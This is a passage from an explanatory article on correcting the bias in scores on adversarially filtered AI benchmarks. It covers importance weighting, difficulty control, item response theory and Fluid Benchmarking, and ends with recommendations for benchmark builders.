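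Zhao and colleagues needed about 4,000 simulated miles to estimate the crash rate, compared with 47 million miles of simulated ordinary traffic for the same precision. These figures are for a simplified model of one car in one kind of manoeuvre. The method requires that every situation that could end in a crash has some chance of appearing in the simulation, just as weighting a benchmark requires that some successes survive the filtering.

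They also criticise tests that only look for the worst case. Such tests can find a car's weaknesses, but they ignore how likely each situation is, so they do not measure real-world risk and may not compare designs fairly. The same criticism applies to an unweighted score on adversarially filtered questions.

Unlike most benchmark builders, the engineers chose situations by their visible circumstances, before anyone knew whether the car would crash, and had a record of how often those circumstances occur. A company that logs the requests its model receives could do something similar by testing rare types of request more heavily and weighting the results by how common each type is.

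### Controlling for difficulty

If a builder did not record selection rates, it may still be possible to correct for the difficulty of the questions. In 2023, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, started from the fact that overall accuracy is an average over difficulty levels:

accuracy = Σ (share of questions at difficulty h) × (accuracy at difficulty h)

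An adversarially filtered benchmark has a larger share of difficult questions than the pool it was drawn from. A question's difficulty here is the average error of a range of earlier models on it. If the questions kept at each difficulty level are typical of that level, a model's accuracy at each level is the same on the benchmark as in the pool. Researchers can then estimate the model's accuracy on the whole pool by measuring its accuracy at each level on the benchmark and weighting each result by that level's share of the pool.

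Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested this on three sets of small images. Half of each adversarial set was a random sample and the other half consisted of the hardest remaining images. In some versions they also balanced the hard images, so that each class, such as shirts or trousers, had the same number. They trained a network on each set, estimated its accuracy on the original images, and then measured it:

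| Images and network | Adversarial set | Estimate for original images | Measured on original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, convolutional network | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Everyday objects, simple network | 26.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Clothing, simple network, hard images balanced by class | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

The first two estimates are very accurate. The third is almost 4 points too high because balancing the classes changed which images represented each level of difficulty. The hard clothing images in the adversarial set were no longer typical of hard clothing images in general.

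### Item response theory and Fluid Benchmarking

Controlling for difficulty requires a measure of difficulty. Item response theory, which testing organisations developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of those who answer them together. A common version gives the probability of a right answer as

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. On a question with b = 0 and a = 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance and a model with an ability of −1 has a 27% chance. If a is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%.

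Researchers fit all these numbers at once to a table of which models answered which questions correctly. The fitted formula can then predict a model's score on an easier test from its score on a hard one. If a model correctly answers half of the questions with a difficulty of 2, its ability is about 2, and the formula predicts a score of 88% on questions with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

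In September 2025, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the theory to choose questions for each model individually. They first fitted it to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, including HellaSwag. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, asks a model one question, estimates its ability, and then picks the question with the highest value of

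information = a² × P(right) × (1 − P(right))

This favours questions that discriminate well and that the model has about an even chance of getting right. The test ends after a set number of questions or once the estimate is precise enough.

Fluid Benchmarking chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers, never on its answer to that question. It therefore does not select by outcome, even though it is designed to give strong models hard questions.

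Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six language models, using dozens of snapshots from each model's training. They measured the error in predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its rank on another that tests the same ability, and how much scores fluctuated from one snapshot to the next. Lower is better for both measures, and a perfectly steady rise in scores would have a fluctuation of about 1.

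| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 100 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Estimated ability from random questions | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

Much of the improvement in ranking comes from estimating ability instead of accuracy, and scores are steadier at 100 questions mostly because the questions are chosen individually. The method also rarely picks questions with wrong answer keys, because strong models gain little or no advantage on them and their discrimination is therefore low. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, a set of 100 questions chosen this way contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

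The method is less suited to questions that every model has failed, which are the questions a strict failure filter keeps. If none of the 102 models answered a question correctly, the theory provides no basis for estimating how hard it is, and all such questions effectively get the same maximum difficulty.

Fitting the theory also takes many results for each question. Public item-level results for Phan and colleagues' exam cover 19 systems and 1,792 questions, but include only 39% of the system-question pairs, or about seven results per question. These give only a rough estimate of each question's difficulty. Predicting a model's score on the original pool would also require results on the rejected questions.

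### Errors peculiar to one model

Difficulty control and this form of item response theory both assume that a question is equally difficult for every model. The usual fitting procedure also assumes that a model's answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known. Neither method accounts for questions being included because one particular model failed them.

To see the consequences, suppose that models other than A and B find all 1,000 questions in the pool equally hard. A is the adversary, B shares many of its errors, and C's errors are unrelated to A's. The benchmark again has A's 250 failures and 30 of its successes, and the models' answers do not change:

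| Model | Whole pool | Benchmark, unweighted | Corrected for difficulty | Weighted by chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 11% | 11% | 75% |
| B | 75% | 45% | 45% | 75% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The difficulty correction changes nothing because all the questions count as equally hard. Item response theory would also rank C first and A last, since its ability estimates depend only on the number of right answers when all questions have the same difficulty and discrimination. Weighting recovers all three scores because it uses the selection rates and doesn't require a theory of why models fail.

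Mehrbakhsh and colleagues did not test this case, because the networks they evaluated were not used to select the hard images. Their method should work best for models like C. Active testing remains unbiased when errors are unique to one model, but it becomes less precise if the surrogate does not predict those errors.

### What benchmark builders can do

Most of these corrections depend on information that only the builder has. Five steps would make filtered scores much easier to interpret:

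1. *Publish the size of the pool and the number of questions that survived each stage.* Readers need these figures to calculate weights and to check whether a model's confidence on its failures exceeds the 1 − q limit for a calibrated model. Builders should count distinct questions as well as attempts.

2. *Keep a random sample from before the filtering.* It should go through the same checks of wording and answer keys as the rest. With 500 such questions, a model's accuracy on the pool has a typical chance error of about 2 points, and its calibration needs no correction for selection. Researchers can also use the sample to find out whether the filtered questions look different from ordinary ones.

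3. *Filter with models that the leaderboard will not rank.* This removes the direct penalty for being the adversary. Relatives of the filtering models, and other models with similar blind spots, can still lose out, so builders should also repeat the family test from M-GATE, which rescores all the models without the questions that one family helped to select.

4. *Run the filtering models again on the questions they failed.* A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has a 20% chance of failing it once, but only a 0.8% chance of failing it three times in a row if the attempts are independent. Repeated runs therefore remove most questions that survived through bad luck. Publishing how many answers changed would also show how much of a later rise in scores could be regression to the mean.

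5. *Report overconfidence with its sign, separately for each level of difficulty.* Calibration error cannot distinguish a model that is too confident on hard questions from one that is not confident enough on easy ones. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy as a curve over difficulty and suggest that calibration could have a curve of its own. The difficulty levels should come from other models or from a separate run, so that the same unlucky answers do not count twice.
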